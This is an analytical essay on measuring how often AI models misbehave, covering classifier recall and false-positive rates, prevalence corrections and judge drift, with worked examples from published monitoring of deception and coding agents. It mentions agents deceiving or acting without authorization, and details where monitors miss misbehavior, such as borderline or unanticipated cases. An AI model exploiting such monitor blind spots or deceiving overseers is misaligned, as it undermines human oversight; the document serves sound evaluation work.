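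Whether a transcript is enough to apply the label depends on how the label is defined. If it means that the agent did something the user had not authorized, the evaluator has to ask the user or record the case as undecidable. If it means that the agent acted without having seen any authorization, a complete log is enough. Under the second definition, an agent that deletes data after guessing correctly that the user wanted it gone counts as misbehaving in both tests and production. This definition is much easier to apply consistently, but it includes some acts that no user would object to.

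OpenAI's grader wrongly flagged permitted translations, which lowered GPT-5.5's score for hateful content. On a benchmark of difficult prompts modeled on production conversations, the model scored 0.868, meaning that the grader passed 86.8% of its answers. GPT-5.4 Thinking had scored 0.943. Taken at face value, these scores mean that the share of hateful answers more than doubled, from 5.7% to 13.2%. OpenAI didn't publish the number of flagged translations, so outsiders can't work out what the score should have been. It also didn't explain why the older model scored higher. GPT-5.4 Thinking may have refused more of the translations, in which case the grader penalized the newer model for being more helpful.

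If a grader wrongly flags some permitted translations of hateful text, its label may not be equivalent in tests and production, even if it treats every translation alike. Suppose it flags 30% of these translations and 0.1% of all other innocent answers. If the translations make up 20% of the innocent answers in a test, the false-positive rate is about 6%. If they make up 0.1% of the innocent answers in production, the rate is about 0.13%. The numbers are invented, but any test that concentrates difficult requests will have this effect. The evaluator can write an exception for translation into the rubric, or compare the two settings separately for each kind of request.

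De-identification, by contrast, may add errors on the production side. OpenAI hasn't explained how it could make a true statement look fabricated, but inconsistent name substitution is one possible cause. For example, a user might paste in a contract and ask who signed it, and the model might answer correctly. If the de-identification software then put one substitute name in the model's reasoning and another in its answer, a grader that looks for answers that contradict the reasoning would find a contradiction the software had created.

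An evaluator could test for this by grading transcripts whose statements are known to be true, both before and after de-identification. Any extra flags in the second round would come from the software's changes to the text. It would make sense to test each model separately, because altered text might cause more false flags for a model that makes more factual claims per response, as GPT-5.5 does.

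### Blatant misbehavior and mild misbehavior

A medical test can look better in a study than in a clinic. Ransohoff and Feinstein described this problem in 1978, observing that studies often include too narrow a range of sick and healthy people. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains how it arises. Many diseases lie on a continuum, with a threshold that separates the sick from the healthy, and every measurement has some error. A small error can easily change the result for someone just above the threshold, but rarely for someone far above it. The test will therefore miss a larger share of the sick people in a population where more of them have mild cases.

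They illustrate the effect with an imaginary test for bacterial infection. In one study, which compares 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 people from an orthopedic clinic, the test detects 97% of infections and correctly gives a negative result for 97% of the uninfected. In a study of the general population, the figures are 72% and 92%. If 10% of a doctor's patients have the infection, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection based on the clinic figures, but only 50% based on the general population figures.

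Gaps of similar size appear in real data. In *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, Lunet, Peleteiro and colleagues (2009) examined stomach samples from patients in Portugal and Mozambique for the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*. They used the same sampling protocol and the same experienced pathologists for both countries. Among patients in whom a DNA test had found the bacterium, the pathologists saw it under the microscope in 100 of 104 Portuguese samples (96.2%) but only 63 of 95 Mozambican ones (66.3%). This is probably because the Mozambican infections were milder. Among patients who tested positive by both methods, 20.6% of the Mozambicans had a low density of bacteria, compared with 5.0% of the Portuguese. The laboratories prepared the DNA differently, but the researchers argue that if this caused the DNA test to miss infections, the true gap is even larger.

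The choice of innocent cases also affects how accurate a classifier appears. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, a guide to bias in such research, warns that studies which recruit patients and controls separately tend to compare the sickest people with the healthiest, which inflates the test's apparent accuracy for both groups. A developer who checks a classifier only on brazen lies and plainly honest answers makes the same mistake, because production traffic also contains slight exaggerations that are easy to miss and honest answers that look suspicious.

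A classifier can thus lose equivalence between tests and production even if it treats each transcript the same way in both. Meredith's condition concerns the exact value of the trait, which here is the severity of a lie. A lie of a given severity may be equally likely to be flagged in both settings, but overall recall will be lower in production if the lies there are milder. Evaluators can account for this by measuring recall separately at each level of severity. If they know how severe the production cases are, they can then calculate overall recall in production.

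### The recall of OpenAI's coding-agent monitor

OpenAI's evaluation of the monitor it uses on coding agents shows how much recall can depend on the cases tested. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI tested the monitor on two constructed sets of misbehavior and on transcripts that its staff had labeled.

| Transcripts | What counts as detection | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| One constructed test set | A flag from the monitor | 100.0% |
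| Another constructed test set | A flag from the monitor | 99.1% |
| 21 real internal transcripts labeled severity 3 | Severity 3 or higher | 97.6% |
| 63 transcripts labeled borderline severity 3 | Severity 3 or higher | 69% |
| The same 63 transcripts | Severity 2 or higher | 98.2% |
| Severity 3 production cases, with their category removed from the monitor's prompt | Severity 3 or higher | Less than half |
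| The same production cases and prompt | Severity 2 or higher | 95% |

The detection rates for constructed cases and clear real ones are close, which is some evidence of equal recall when misbehavior is blatant. But 21 transcripts is a very small sample. OpenAI had the monitor grade each one ten times, and 97.6% corresponds to 205 detections in 210 attempts. The margin of error would be about two percentage points if the attempts were independent, but the monitor is likely to miss a transcript again if it has missed it once. The five misses may all come from one difficult transcript or from five that the monitor usually catches.

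Grading the same transcripts repeatedly shows how consistent the monitor is on them, but gives little evidence of how it would do on new ones. A monitor that consistently missed one in eight real cases would still have about a 6% chance of catching every case in a random sample of 21. The percentages for the 63 borderline transcripts don't correspond to whole numbers of transcripts either, so they presumably also average repeated gradings.

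OpenAI doesn't report how it chose the 21 real transcripts, and its method could also have raised the figure. If it found them through its usual review of high-severity flags, the sample would exclude any cases the monitor missed.

Some of the apparent misses behind the 69% may be reasonable judgments, because a transcript on the border between severity 2 and severity 3 may truly belong to either level. The share of borderline cases would still affect any measured rate of severe misbehavior. If all the severe cases in a test were clear ones, the monitor would find 97.6% of them. If four out of five in production were borderline, it would find about 75%. With the same true prevalence in both settings, the measured rate would be 23% lower in production.

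Lowering the threshold to severity 2 would nearly remove this difference, since the monitor catches 98.2% of the borderline cases at that threshold. But the rate would then also include all the misbehavior that really is severity 2, which is far more common, so it would no longer describe the same behavior.

The experiment that removed categories from the monitor's prompt concerns misbehavior that nobody has anticipated. Test designers mostly build cases around failures they know about, and the monitor's prompt describes those failures. Agents in real use can fail in ways that neither covers. If these failures resemble the categories OpenAI removed, the monitor would detect nearly all of them but underrate the severity of most, so a measured rate of severe misbehavior would miss more in production than in tests. OpenAI is developing further monitoring stages to pick out unusual cases that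 the monitor grades as severity 1 or 2. These stages should help reviewers find new kinds of failure, but using them only in production would make the measurement procedure there differ from the one used in tests.

### Checking equivalence with human labels

The direct way to check whether a classifier performs equivalently in tests and in real use is to have people label samples from both without seeing its outputs, then compare its error rates in the two settings. The samples need to include transcripts the classifier did not flag, because flagged transcripts are enough to measure its precision but contain none of its misses.

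Suppose the classifier flags 1,000 of 100,000 production turns. Reviewers label 200 of the flagged turns and find that 160 are deceptive, which suggests that 800 of all the flagged turns are deceptive. They also label 2,000 of the 99,000 unflagged turns and find two deceptive ones, which suggests that the classifier missed 99. Estimated recall is 800 out of 899, or 89%, and the false-positive rate is about 0.2%. The reviewers repeat this on test transcripts and compare the results.

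The recall estimate in this example is weak despite all the reading, because it depends on only two discovered misses. Reviewers could find two by chance if the true number of misses were anywhere from about 12 to about 360, so recall could lie between 69% and 98%. Reviewers can find more misses by concentrating on suspicious turns, such as those that scored just below the threshold, but they then have to weight each turn to account for its chance of selection. In Crayton's study, the pipeline's precision under the neutral prompt was 66.7% in a sample enriched with hard cases and 95.8% in a balanced one. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that on content platforms, error rates from a convenient validation set will be wrong for actual traffic if the riskiest and most widely seen posts are also the hardest to label.

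Reviewers shouldn't know whether a transcript comes from a test, because they may expect more misbehavior in tests. This is hard because test transcripts often look artificial and reviewers need facts that could reveal the setting. One solution is to attach a short note in the same format to every transcript, stating for example that the browser returned no results, without saying who or what caused the failure. Reviewers should also be able to answer that they can't tell. If they do so more often for production transcripts, the evaluator learns how often the log lacks the fact needed to decide.

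Using a second language model as the reviewer, as Crayton did, would be cheaper, but two models can agree because they make the same mistake, such as labeling permitted translation as hate speech. Jacobs and Wallach make the same point about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend and counts an arrest as a new offense. Its scores would probably agree with those of other tools that rely on arrests, and that agreement wouldn't reveal that they all miss crimes that never led to an arrest.

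Crayton calculates that detecting a ten-point difference between false-positive rates of around 20% to 30% takes 292 labeled innocent cases in each condition. In production, where a useful classifier has a false-positive rate far below 1%, the important differences are fractions of a point, and detecting them takes many more cases. The evaluator also needs enough true cases at each level of severity. If recall at each level is the same in tests and production but overall recall differs, the cause is the mix of cases. If recall differs within a level, the classifier is treating similar behavior differently, and the evaluator should look for a cause such as transcript length or altered names.

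When error rates do differ, the evaluator can still correct each measured rate, but only with the error rates from the setting where that rate was measured. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied judges that graded two models' answers to the same biology questions. He measured each judge's quality as its recall (the share of correct answers it accepts) minus its false-positive rate. Mistral Large scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09, barely better than guessing, on answers from Gemma 3 12B. Fiedler found that correcting both models' results with the judge's error rates on one of them could reverse a comparison, making the better model look worse with high confidence. In a simulation with a poor judge whose quality differed greatly between models, the shared correction did worse than no correction.

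Fiedler recommends checking the difference in this summary figure before sharing a correction, but he says a small difference is necessary, not sufficient. In the example from Chouldechova and colleagues, the figure was 0.6 for both systems, but the measured rates were still 14 points apart. An evaluator therefore has to compare recall and the false-positive rate separately.

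## How rare behavior magnifies classifier errors

A classifier can have the same recall and false-positive rate in tests and in production and still produce flag rates that are hard to compare. Nearly everything in production is innocent, so false alarms can make up a large share of the items flagged there. Any difference in recall between the settings would add to this problem.

### From the true rate to the flagged rate

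Let *p* be the prevalence, *s* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate. Flagged true cases make up a share *s*·*p* of all items and flagged innocent ones a share *f*·(1 − *p*), so the flagged rate *q* is

*q* = *s*·*p* + *f*·(1 − *p*)

Suppose a model deceives in 30% of its responses in a laboratory test and 0.1% in production. A classifier that detects deception has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% in both settings.

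| | Laboratory | Production |
|---|---|---|
| True prevalence | 30% | 0.1% |
| Deceptive responses flagged, as a share of all responses | 27% | 0.09% |
| Honest responses flagged, as a share of all responses | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Flagged rate | 27.7% | 1.09% |
| Precision | 97% | 8% |

Deception is 300 times as common in the test as in production, but the flagged rate is only 25 times as high. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the formula for precision as *s*·*p*/*q*. Precision is therefore much lower in production, where eleven of every twelve flags are false, even though the classifier is equally good in both settings.

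Classifier errors also obscure trends when the behavior is rare. If a new model deceived half as often in both settings, the flagged rate would fall from 27.7% to 14.4% in the laboratory but only from 1.09% to 1.04% in production. A developer would probably dismiss the production change as noise.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that a judge overstates rates below a certain point and understates rates above it. In the notation used here, that point is *f*/(*f* + 1 − *s*), or 9.1% for this classifier. The measured laboratory rate is therefore too low and the measured production rate is more than ten times too high, so both errors shrink the gap between them.

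### Correcting the flagged rate

An evaluator who knows *s* and *f* can solve the equation for the prevalence:

*p* = (*q* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for screening tests. The numerator subtracts the false-positive rate, and the denominator rescales what is left. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* points out that the estimator fails when *s* equals *f*, because the test then flags cases and non-cases at the same rate. In the example, (1.089 − 1)/(90 − 1) gives the correct 0.1%.

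The evaluator never knows *f* exactly, though. The next table shows how the corrected rates change when the evaluator's value for *f* shifts by a tenth of a percentage point and the flagged rates stay the same.

| Value used for *f* | Corrected laboratory rate | Corrected production rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 30.1% | 0.21% |
| 1.0% | 30.0% | 0.10% |
| 1.1% | 29.9% | −0.01% |

If the classifier's false-positive rate is 0.9%, an evaluator who assumes 1% will report less than half the true production rate, and one who assumes 1.1% will get a negative rate. The same errors hardly change the laboratory estimate. Errors in recall affect the production estimate much less. Taking *s* as 80% instead of 90% would only raise it from 0.10% to 0.11%.

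Estimating *f* precisely takes a lot of labeling. The standard error of a proportion estimated from *N* items is √(*f*(1 − *f*)/*N*). To reduce it to 0.01 percentage points when *f* is 1%, people would have to label 0.01 × 0.99/0.0001² = 990,000 responses without the behavior. Even then, the 95% interval for the production rate would run from about 0.08% to 0.12%.

Fiedler warns that the correction becomes unstable when recall minus the false-positive rate is small. In this example the difference is 0.89, which is excellent for a judge. The problem here is that the false-positive rate is ten times the prevalence, which a developer who checked only the difference would miss.

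Epidemiologists had the same problem with antibody surveys during the COVID-19 pandemic. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, object that the correction often gives negative estimates and treats the test's error rates as certain. Rogan and Gladen proposed an interval that allows for uncertain error rates, but according to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, it performs poorly because it relies on a normal approximation.

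*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a classifier to decide which of 65,704 pairs were similar. The classifier wrongly flagged three of 94 labeled pairs, so the paper estimated its false-positive rate at 3.2% and set the corrected rate to zero whenever the flagged rate fell below that. To account for uncertainty, the paper recomputed the corrected rate 10,000 times with resampled papers and error rates. But three errors in 94 are compatible with a false-positive rate from about 1% to 9%. If the false-positive rate were 1.1%, a flagged rate of 3% would mean a true rate of about 2%, which the correction would set to zero.

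### Where human labels do the most good

Lee and colleagues give a formula for the correction's variance, which shows which labels are worth paying for. With *n* items that only the classifier has labeled, *m*₀ innocent items that people have also labeled and *m*₁ true cases that people have also labeled, it is approximately

[*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)²·*f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + *p*²·*s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁] / (*s* − *f*)²

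The last term in the brackets, which comes from uncertainty about recall, contains *p*². At a prevalence of 0.1%, that factor is one in a million, so labels on deceptive responses barely help. The most efficient split of labels is about 330 innocent responses for every deceptive one in the production example, and about three for every four in the laboratory example.

The people doing this labeling could instead read a random sample of production responses and count the deceptive ones. Lee and colleagues compare these two uses of a fixed labeling budget, assuming that classifier labels are free and unlimited. Under that assumption, the correction needs about a fifth as many human labels as direct counting when the prevalence is 30%, but about 13 times as many when it is 0.1%. For a classifier with these error rates, the correction beats direct counting only above a prevalence of about 1.4%.

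Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Counting human votes directly would have been more efficient than correcting any of the judges. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, the correction was more efficient even with GPT-4.1-mini. The corrected Chatbot Arena rates had 95% intervals 18 to 27 percentage points wide, which may be narrow enough for a win rate near 50% but would be useless for a deception rate near 0.1%.

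### The accuracy of the GPT-5 deception monitor

OpenAI measured 81% precision and 84% recall for its GPT-5 monitor on "an internal dataset of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations". It did not publish the size of the dataset or the share of deceptive conversations in it. The share doesn't affect recall, which is calculated only from the deceptive conversations, but it has a large effect on precision.

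Suppose half of the conversations were deceptive, as in many validation sets. For every 100 deceptive conversations, the monitor would flag 84. To have a precision of 81%, it would also have to flag about 20 of 100 honest ones, which is a false-positive rate of almost 20%. With that false-positive rate and a true prevalence of 2%, the monitor would flag

0.84 × 2% + 0.197 × 98% ≈ 21%

of production responses. It actually flagged 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's. Either the dataset contained a much smaller share of deceptive conversations, or its honest conversations were harder to judge than ordinary traffic.

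The flagged rate *q* is a weighted average of *s* and *f*, so if the monitor is better than guessing, its false-positive rate *f* can't be higher than *q*. For gpt-5-thinking's production responses, this means *f* is at most about 2.1%. If *f* was no higher on the validation set, deceptive conversations made up at most about 10% of that set.

Even with this ceiling, very different conclusions are possible. The table is based on the assumptions that the 84% recall is correct and that the monitor made errors at the same rates on both models' responses.

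| False-positive rate | True rate, gpt-5-thinking | True rate, o3 | o3's rate divided by gpt-5-thinking's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5% | 5.7% | 2.3 |
| 0.4% | 2.0% | 5.3% | 2.6 |
| 1.0% | 1.3% | 4.6% | 3.5 |
| 1.5% | 0.7% | 4.0% | 5.5 |
| 2.0% | 0.1% | 3.4% | 28 |

If the 81% precision holds for gpt-5-thinking's production responses, the results are close to the row for 0.4%. The true rate is then about 2.0%, nearly the same as the flagged rate, because the false alarms and misses almost cancel. But with the same error rates, precision on o3's responses would be about 92%. The monitor therefore can't have 81% precision on both models' traffic unless its recall or false-positive rate differed between them.

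Every row supports OpenAI's claim that gpt-5-thinking deceived less than o3. If the false-positive rate *f* was above zero and equal for both models, the improvement was larger than the published figures suggest. If *f* was higher for o3, the improvement could be smaller than they suggest.

Precision is also easy to misread. The AEI article says the monitor "correctly flags deceptive or harmful reasoning 81 percent of the time", which sounds like another recall figure. But the 81% is precision, the chance that a flag is right. A reader who wants to apply it to ChatGPT's traffic needs to know that it came from a sample with a similar prevalence of such reasoning.

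### When one message in 10,000 doubles the rate

OpenAI faced much lower rates when it measured how ChatGPT handles users in distress. On October 3, 2025, it updated ChatGPT's default model with the help of more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how common these conversations are and how much the model's responses improved in production, and it reports the model's test scores.

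| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of users in a week | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in undesired responses in production | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| Compliant responses in tests, old model | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Compliant responses in tests, new model | 92% | 91% | 97% |

One message in 10,000 (0.01%) suggests psychosis or mania. If OpenAI loosened its definition enough to count one more message in every 10,000, the measured rate would double, while the same change would raise a rate of 30% by only 0.01 percentage points. Even a reasonable definition could have this effect, because OpenAI's mental health taxonomy also covers milder signs, such as isolated delusions, and separating those from psychosis requires judgment.

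The two figures for suicide use different definitions. The share of users covers people whose conversations include explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, while the share of messages also covers suicidal ideation and implicit indicators. Dividing one figure by the other would therefore be a poor way to estimate how many such messages an affected user sends.

OpenAI explains in a footnote that when a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. At that prevalence, a classifier with 90% recall can wrongly flag no more than about one innocent message in 11,000 if at least half of its flags are to be correct.

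Counting users instead of messages can magnify the false alarms again. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags one innocent message in 100,000, and a single flagged message is enough to count a user. Someone who sends 100 messages a week would have a 0.1% chance of being counted by mistake, which is more than the 0.07% of users OpenAI reports for psychosis and mania. OpenAI doesn't explain how it turns flagged messages into a count of users, so this may not apply to its figures.

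Small errors in these rates correspond to many people. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* multiplies the shares by roughly 800 million weekly users to get about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with possible suicidal tendencies. An error of 0.01 percentage points in either share would add or remove 80,000 people. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change significantly as its definitions, methods and users' behavior change.

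The model's measured improvement also differs between the tests and production. In the mental health test, undesired responses fell from 73% to 8%, a relative drop of 89%, compared with 65% in production. For emotional reliance, the drop was 94% in the test and 80% in production. For suicide and self-harm, the drops were similar, at 61% in the test and 65% in production, although the production figure also reflects additional safeguards.

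False alarms could explain the larger gaps. If the true rate of bad mental health responses in production also fell by 89%, but 27% of the original flags were false alarms and their number stayed constant, the flagged rate would fall by 65%. The test design is another possible cause. OpenAI built the tests around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The old model was bound to do badly on those cases, which exaggerates the improvement. The published figures aren't enough to separate the two explanations, and OpenAI cautions that the tests' error rates don't represent average production traffic.

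### Reviewing the flags

The simplest remedy is to have people read the responses the classifier flagged. In a sample of 100,000 production responses from the worked example, the classifier flags 1,089, of which 90 are deceptive, and misses another 10 deceptive responses. If reviewers read all the flagged responses and discard the 999 false alarms, the evaluator can divide the remaining 90 by the recall of 0.9 to get 100 deceptive responses, or 0.1% of the sample.

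This calculation doesn't use the false-positive rate. Its standard error is about 0.011 percentage points, roughly the same as the Rogan–Gladen correction gives after reviewers label 990,000 responses without the behavior. When the behavior is rare, reviewers' time is better spent reading about a thousand flagged responses.

However, the method depends on recall, which can't be measured from the flags. If recall were 60% instead of 90%, the same 90 confirmed cases would mean a true rate of 0.15%.

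Reviewers also make mistakes, and each false alarm is another chance to make one. If they wrongly confirmed 5% of the 999 false alarms, they would add 50 cases to the 90 real ones, and the estimate would rise to about 0.16%. Some judgments are harder than a 5% error rate implies. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's responses to sensitive conversations agreed with one another in 71% to 77% of cases. For GPT-5, OpenAI had people check a grader of factual claims, and they agreed with it 75% of the time. After inspecting the disagreements by hand, OpenAI concluded that the grader tended to find more factual errors than the people did.

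### Sampling where cases are likely

Stratified sampling speeds up the search for cases the classifier missed. The evaluator sorts the traffic by how suspicious it looks, has people label more of the suspicious part, and weights each part's results by its share of all traffic.

OpenAI has developed a tool called LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively) for choosing what to label. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the content of a text. LASER combines logistic classifiers, which are simple models that estimate a probability, with reasoning models to pick out data that is especially useful for safety evaluation. To estimate prevalence from a sample chosen this way, an evaluator has to weight it too.

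Suppose a million production responses include 1,000 deceptive ones, and a sorting model puts 900 of those in the most suspicious 1% of traffic. Reviewers label 1,000 responses from that 1% and 1,000 from the rest. They find about 90 deceptive responses (9%) in the suspicious sample and usually none in the other. Weighting each rate by its share of traffic gives 0.01 × 9% + 0.99 × 0% = 0.09%, which is close to the true rate of 0.1%.

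About one time in ten, though, the reviewers will find a deceptive response in the rest. That response represents nearly 1,000 others, so it raises the estimate from 0.09% to 0.19%. Stratified sampling still has a standard error of only 0.033 percentage points, compared with 0.071 for labeling 2,000 responses at random. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the part of the traffic that looks harmless. The best split of the 2,000 labels would put more than three quarters of them there, although someone looking for bad responses would put most of them in the other part.

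### Combining human labels with the classifier's labels

Another approach, prediction-powered inference, starts with the classifier's rate on a large sample and adds the average difference between human labels and the classifier's labels on a smaller sample. If the classifier flags 1.09% of the large sample and overstates the rate by 0.99 percentage points on the smaller one, the estimate is 0.1%.

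The source of the human labels is crucial. Lee and colleagues compare five ways of estimating a rate and show that most, including prediction-powered inference, give wrong estimates when the prevalence in the labeled sample differs from the prevalence in the sample being measured. The difference in prevalence between laboratory and production is an extreme case. The table applies the five methods to the worked example, using human labels from the laboratory only and a true production rate of 0.1%.

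| Method | What the evaluator takes from the laboratory | Estimated production rate |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | Nothing | 1.09% |
| Human labels alone | The prevalence | 30% |
| Prediction-powered inference | The average gap between human and classifier labels | 3.4% |
| Conditional calibration | The share of true cases among flagged and among unflagged items | 5.2% |
| Rogan–Gladen | Recall and the false-positive rate | 0.1% |

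Two of the corrections make the production estimate worse than leaving it uncorrected. In the laboratory, true cases are common and the classifier misses a tenth of them, so it underestimates the deception rate by 2.3 points. Prediction-powered inference adds those 2.3 points to the production rate. Conditional calibration applies the laboratory rate of deception among unflagged responses, 4%, which is far too high for production.

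The Rogan–Gladen estimator gives the right answer because the example assumes exactly the same recall and false-positive rate in both settings. If the false-positive rate in production were 0.9%, the same calculation would put the rate of the behavior slightly below zero. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also assumes, in calculating the estimator's error, that the labeled sample is independent of the sample the evaluator wants to measure.

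Prediction-powered inference is valid if people label a random sample of production traffic, but the classifier then contributes very little. With the full correction, the variance in this example would be about ten times that of simply counting the human labels, because the classifier's false alarms swamp the true cases. A refinement that Fiedler describes, PPI++, multiplies the classifier's contribution by a factor λ chosen to reduce the variance:

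estimate = human rate in the labeled sample + λ·(flagged rate in the large sample − flagged rate in the labeled sample)

The evaluator ignores the classifier when λ is zero and applies the full correction when λ is one. The best value in the production example is about 0.08, which reduces the variance by only 7% compared with human labels alone. In the laboratory example, the classifier reduces the variance by 83%.

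More elaborate estimators have the same limit. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes one that replaces each of the classifier's labels with the share of true cases people found among items with that label, then adjusts the result using the human-labeled sample. Fiedler notes that an estimator of this type is equivalent to PPI++ for yes-or-no labels when samples are large. A better estimator can prevent bias, but a classifier whose flags are 92% false provides little information about a rate of 0.1%. Lowering the classifier's false-positive rate would help much more than improving the estimator.

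### When nobody finds a case

If reviewers label *N* random responses and find no deceptive ones, the true rate *p* may still be above zero. The chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)^*N*, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*N*. The rule of three therefore uses 3/*N* as the 95% upper limit on the true rate. Reviewers who find no deceptive responses in 3,000 can rule out rates above about 0.1%. To rule out rates above one in 10,000, they would have to read 30,000 and find none.

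The rule also applies to the harmless-looking part of a stratified sample. If reviewers find no cases of the behavior in 1,000 of those responses, the rate there could still be as high as 0.3%, three times the overall rate in the example. An evaluator can calculate beforehand the lowest rate a sample can detect and decide how to report anything lower. OpenAI's researchers similarly locked in their GPT-5.4 forecasts before seeing usage data, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*.

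If a classifier did the search, the limit becomes 3/(*s*·*N*), because the classifier might have missed some cases. OpenAI's monitor found no behavior of the highest severity in 54,218 simulated coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra. With perfect recall and independent tasks, this would limit the true rate to about 0.006%, or one task in 18,000. With a recall of 50%, the limit would double, and with a recall of zero there would be no limit.

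Recall can be close to zero in practice. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that their company, Lumivate, runs to take food and drink orders in chat. An automatic gate checked 100 generated conversations with the agent and flagged none. By the rule of three, someone who trusted the gate would conclude that at most 3% of the conversations had a defect. Human readers confirmed 23 distinct defects in the same conversations. The gate missed all 23, so by the same rule its recall is at most 13%.

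Zhang and colleagues point out that the Rogan–Gladen correction can't fix such a result, because a flagged rate of zero contains no signal to correct. They traced the failure to how the company had connected its software. The language model judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of a set of 220 conversations, but the gate ignored those notes and the judge's scores. It could fail a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. The study is a small company's account of its own product, but the check that exposed the problem would work elsewhere, since it only required people to read conversations that the gate had passed.

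## How classifiers, policies and usage change between measurements

An evaluator who measures a classifier's recall and false-positive rate in March can't assume they still hold in September. By then, the developer may have replaced the judge model, revised the policy or rewritten the software that prepares the transcripts. Users may have found new uses for the product, and a newer model may explain its reasoning less fully. Any of these changes can alter the measured rate of misbehavior even if the model is no more inclined to misbehave than before.

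When a published failure rate changes, outsiders often can't tell whether the model, the grader or the prompts changed. Williams and colleagues list the failure rates from the GPT-5.4 card for OpenAI's test of difficult prompts. For hateful content, GPT-5.2 failed 2.1% of the time and GPT-5.4 failed 5.7%. In the GPT-5.5 card of April 2026, OpenAI's scores work out to 7.3% for GPT-5.2 and the same 5.7% for GPT-5.4, so the newer model now looks better instead of worse. GPT-5.1's rate for non-violent wrongdoing fell from 16.3% to 1.0% between the same two cards. OpenAI notes that values for older models come from their latest versions and may vary slightly from those at launch, but it doesn't explain differences this large.

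| What changes | Why the measured rate moves | How to isolate the effect |
|---|---|---|
| The judge model | It labels the same transcripts differently | Score stored transcripts with both judges |
| The rubric or policy | Different acts count as misbehavior | Have one judge score stored transcripts under both rubrics |
| The preprocessing | The judge reads different text | Put the same raw transcripts through both versions of the software |
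| Usage | People ask for different things | Have one model answer old and new prompts, and grade both sets the same way |
| The monitored model's readability | The judge misses more or fewer true cases | Measure recall separately for each model |

### Changes to the judge model

OpenAI's graders changed after the GPT-5 card, so Williams and colleagues had to recompute GPT-5's rates on the difficult prompts before comparing it with its successors. They don't report how much the rates changed.

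Upgrading a judge can also make a stable result look like a decline. OpenAI tests its simulated coding sessions by having a judge model pick the real session from a pair, so if the simulation were perfect, the judge would be wrong half the time. GPT-5.4 Thinking was wrong in 47.5% of pairs with simulated GPT-5.5 sessions, and GPT-5.6 Sol was wrong in 42.6% of pairs with simulated Astra sessions. The simulation may have become less realistic, or the newer judge may be better at detecting simulated sessions.

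Newer judge models are not always stricter than their predecessors, so evaluators cannot correct for an upgrade by assuming that they are. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared three pairs of successive open-weight models that scored the same machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.30 standard deviations on a small constructed set, but by only 0.11 on a broader pool, where the margin of error included zero. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals in the broader pool the same score. Its written comments were still specific to each proposal, so someone reading a few of them might not have noticed that the scores no longer distinguished most proposals from one another.

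Other comparisons also found no consistent direction of change. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version updates of models that score essays and found that severity shifted in all five. Agreement improved when Sonnet 4.5 replaced Sonnet 4, then fell by more when Sonnet 4.6 replaced Sonnet 4.5. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared Qwen3 judges from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion brought a robust improvement.

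These studies mostly concern quality scores, but a small shift in scores can greatly change the rate of a rare flag. Suppose a judge's suspicion scores follow a bell curve and the classifier flags the top 0.2% of production transcripts. If a new judge raises every score by 0.3 standard deviations and the threshold stays the same, the classifier will flag 0.5%. In a test where it used to flag 30%, it will flag 41%. The production rate rises by a factor of 2.5, and the test rate by a factor of only 1.4.

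### Changes to the rubric and the processing

In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) measured the effect of changing only the judge's prompt. Li kept Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge but instructed it to reserve the top score for flawless work and to choose the lower score when in doubt. On a scale from 0 to 1, average scores for assistant answers fell by 0.04 to 0.15 on four of five qualities. Scores for summaries fell by 0.10 to 0.23. The two prompts produced the same score for a summary's overall quality only 26% of the time.

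A developer may also widen a rubric to make it more complete. In its simulations of internal coding work, OpenAI reported severity 3 misbehavior in 0.01% of cases for both GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5. The Astra card reports a rate of 0.135% for GPT-5.6 Sol, about 13 times as high. But OpenAI had since expanded the categories it tracks from 6 to 11, and the two simulations used different tasks. Comparing Sol with Astra avoids this problem because both models were tested on the same tasks with the same monitor.

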